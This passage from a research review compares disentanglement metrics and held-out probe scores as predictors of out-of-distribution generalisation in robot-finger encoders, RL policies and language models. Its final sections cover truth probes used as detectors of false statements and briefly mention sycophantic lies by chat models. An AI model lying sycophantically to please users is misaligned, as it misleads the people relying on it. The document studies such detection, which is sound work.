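Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) later tested a similar idea with many more encoders in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on pictures of a simulated robot finger with three joints next to a coloured cube. The seven factors were the three joint angles and the cube's position (two coordinates), rotation and colour. Half of the encoders also received weak supervision from pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor. With this supervision, 29% of them reached a DCI disentanglement above 0.99, which is almost perfect.

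They then trained small models to predict the factors from the frozen representations, using only some of the cube's colours, and tested them on others. The generalisation score is the mean absolute error over all factors except colour, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the milder version of the test, the encoder's training data included the test colours but the predictor's did not. In the harder version, neither included them, or the test used photographs of a real robot.

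The milder version resembles training an object probe in the pink room and testing it in the green one. It differs from the DARLA score in three ways. First, the test pictures contain a colour absent from the predictor's training data, whereas DARLA's probes were trained on every room and every object, and only the pairings were new. Second, the predictors were not linear. Dittadi and colleagues tried boosted trees, random forests and neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Third, the score is an error in a continuous quantity, so a small shift that could flip a classifier's labels raises the error only gradually.

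Disentangled encoders had lower errors in the milder version. The correlation was strong for boosted trees but mild for neural networks, which can combine latents freely and seemed to benefit only from very high disentanglement. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, suggests that when a factor depends on a single latent, the network reliably learns to ignore all the others, including the one that will take an unfamiliar value. Even then, the network needs some variety in its training data. When trained only on red cubes, it appeared to overfit, and its error was no longer very low.

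When the colours were new to the encoder too, disentanglement mattered much less, and with real photographs its effect was minor at best. Dittadi describes encoders that had separated the factors perfectly in training but often got the cube's rotation wrong when its colour was new. Adding noise to the training pictures made the encoders more robust to such changes, but had no effect when the colours had already been in the encoder's training pictures.

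### 11,520 policies on a robot finger

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used control tasks instead of the prediction task. They trained 11,520 policies, which choose an agent's actions, on top of 240 encoders of the same kind, half of them trained with weak supervision. Some policies had to reach the cube, and others had to push it to a goal. Each policy received the encoder's ten latents along with the exact joint angles and velocities, so the encoder only had to supply the cube's position and rotation.

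Träuble and colleagues trained the policies with four colours. They tested them with four more colours from the encoder's training data, colours absent from that data, a sphere in place of the cube, and the real robot. For each encoder, they also computed the generalisation score with a two-layer network and reversed the score's sign so that higher is better.

The table gives each metric's rank correlation with reward on the reaching task, for policies trained with an L1 penalty on their first layer. The adjusted columns control for how well a network can predict the factors on familiar colours. To compute them, Träuble and colleagues predicted each policy's success from that of the five encoders with the most similar prediction accuracy, subtracted this prediction from the actual success, and correlated the difference with each metric.

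| Property of the encoder | Colours new to the policy only | Adjusted | Colours new to the encoder too | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation score under the same shift | 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Prediction accuracy, familiar colours | 0.34 | – | −0.11 | – |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| MIG | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| SAP | 0.15 | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.14 |

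The generalisation score was the best predictor of reward in both tests, while disentanglement metrics predicted it poorly. Their weak positive correlations with reward in the milder test disappeared after the adjustment, so they probably arose because the more disentangled encoders were also easier to read. Weak supervision produced many disentangled encoders, so a shortage of them can't explain the result. Adding an L1 penalty to help policies ignore irrelevant latents should have favoured axis-aligned codes, but there was still no clear link between reward and disentanglement.

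In the first row, where the encoder had been trained on the colours, as DARLA's had been on its rooms and objects, adjusting for ordinary accuracy also removed the generalisation score's correlation with reward. The correlation remained after adjustment for policies trained without the L1 penalty, so the finding is not general, but it shows why a correlation like DARLA's needs the same check.

When the colours were new to the encoder, the score clearly helped predict reward, since ordinary accuracy on familiar colours had almost no relation to it. In this case the score measures whether the encoder itself fails, which the DARLA test does not measure.

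Most of the correlation came from the cube's position and rotation, the factors that the policy could get only from the encoder. For DARLA's agent, the equivalent factors would be each object's type and location. The DARLA score covers type but not location, and it also covers the room, which the agent can ignore.

Träuble and colleagues also ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, without further training. The generalisation scores correlated with success there too, especially the score computed from real photographs. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders scored well on photographs and tried them on green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of the cube. They did not run a matching group from low-scoring encoders, so this second trial doesn't show how much the selection helped.

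Some new situations are easy enough that no predictor is needed. With a sphere in the colours used for training, every policy came within 5 centimetres on average, although no encoder had been trained on spheres. When the sphere's colours were also new to the encoder, almost 70% of policies still did.

Such scores are useful in practice because discarding poor encoders before training any policies saves a lot of computation. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as learning to predict the factors, and learning to push it took about ten times as much as learning to reach it.

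Neither robot study included a linear probe, so we don't know whether one would work as well for this purpose. Dittadi reports significant correlations with reward when the predictor was a neural network like those inside the agents, but not when it was a boosted tree. If the match between predictor and agent matters, a linear probe may predict the behaviour of an agent with a linear readout better than that of an agent with several layers. DARLA's episodic controller had no layers, so its correlation of r = 0.6 may not hold for other agents.

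### Language models that infer a hidden rule

The study of language models by Zeng and Wang is closer to the DARLA test, since it uses linear classifiers and holds out combinations. The behaviour is also the model's own, with no separate agent on top. In their task, the correct "left" or "right" responses to four nonsense words all reverse when a hidden context changes. After a change, a model that relearns each word separately will get every word wrong once, while a model that infers the new context from its first mistake can answer the other words correctly straight away.

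Zeng and Wang tested eleven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after its initial mistake. To measure the geometry, they scored the 35 divisions of the eight conditions as described earlier, leaving out one condition on each side and averaging over all 16 ways of doing this. Their probe was a linear support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier.

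While the word was displayed, held-out accuracy for context was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference than in those without (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.130), and the parallelism score for context was 0.081 higher. Held-out accuracy for word identity was about 0.99 in both kinds of session. The models always represented the words in a reusable way, but their representation of the context varied with behaviour.

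Ordinary decoding accuracy rose along with held-out accuracy. In a second analysis, Zeng and Wang trained the context classifier on two of the words and tested it on the other two. Held-out accuracy was 0.754 in sessions without inference and 0.850 in sessions with it, while ordinary accuracy was 0.788 and 0.862. Held-out accuracy differed slightly more between the sessions, but ordinary accuracy would have distinguished them nearly as well.

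A high score also did not guarantee inference. Just before the next word appeared, held-out accuracy for context was near 0.90 in sessions without inference, compared with about 0.93 in sessions with it. A linear classifier could therefore decode context across conditions even in the sessions without inference, where the models did not use it for the next word.

Model size complicates the comparison. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with log parameter count was 0.83), and their context was easier to decode. The sessions with inference therefore came disproportionately from larger models, which differ from smaller ones in many ways besides geometry.

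Two experiments that changed the models avoid this problem. In the first, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the task, with new words and new orders. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and held-out accuracy for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666. This shows that inference and held-out accuracy can improve together, but not that either causes the other.

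In the second experiment, they trained the models only on a geometric constraint. For each of three variables (context, response and outcome), the training pushed the difference between its two values to point in the same direction, whatever values the other two variables took. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, even though the models were never trained to predict the next word. Applying the constraint to the upper third of the layers raised accuracy on the first new word by 0.206, while applying it to the lower third raised accuracy by only 0.048, which was not statistically significant.

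This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a geometry favourable to held-out accuracy can change behaviour, not merely accompany it. But the training grouped the representations by the correct response, so it does not isolate the effect of geometry. Some of the gain could come from learning when the correct response is "left" and when it is "right".

### Probes for grammar and truth in new contexts

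Other recent studies test only whether a probe on a language model works in a context absent from the probe's training, without comparing this with the model's behaviour. They matter most to people who want to use the probe as a detector, for example of false statements. The results vary widely between properties. The language probe that Yang and colleagues tested on Gemma 4 kept about 94% accuracy on unfamiliar meanings.

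Probes for grammaticality transfer fairly well to new grammatical phenomena. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using one phenomenon and tested them on others. Most succeeded, though accuracy was higher on the phenomenon they were trained on, by 14.0% on average at the critical part of the sentence and by 6.64% at its end. This advantage was largest in small and medium-sized models.

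A linear probe for truth can fail completely on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a shifted threshold can't be the cause, and the direction itself must have reversed.

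The decomposition into a factor vector and an interaction offers a simple explanation. Suppose the early layers record only whether the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do. That record matches the truth of "Paris is in France" but is the opposite of the truth of "Paris is not in France". The representation then has an interaction between truth and negation but no vector for truth alone, and the alignment between the two contexts is −1. In the middle layers the probes did generalise to negated statements, so the choice of layer can determine whether a detector works on them or gives reversed answers. Accuracy on affirmative statements doesn't reveal this difference, because it is nearly perfect in both the early and middle layers.

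*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, transferred well between some kinds of statement and poorly between others. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and probes for five types of truth worked well on one another. But a probe trained on a set of lies called "expectation-inverted" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them, so the model does have a shared direction for truth, but training on one kind of statement may not find it. A low held-out score can therefore be due to a narrow choice of training contexts as much as to the model's geometry.

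Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes transferred between the five types of truth and sycophantic lies (false answers that please the user) much better in base models than in the chat models made from them, so a held-out score from a base model may not apply to its chat version.
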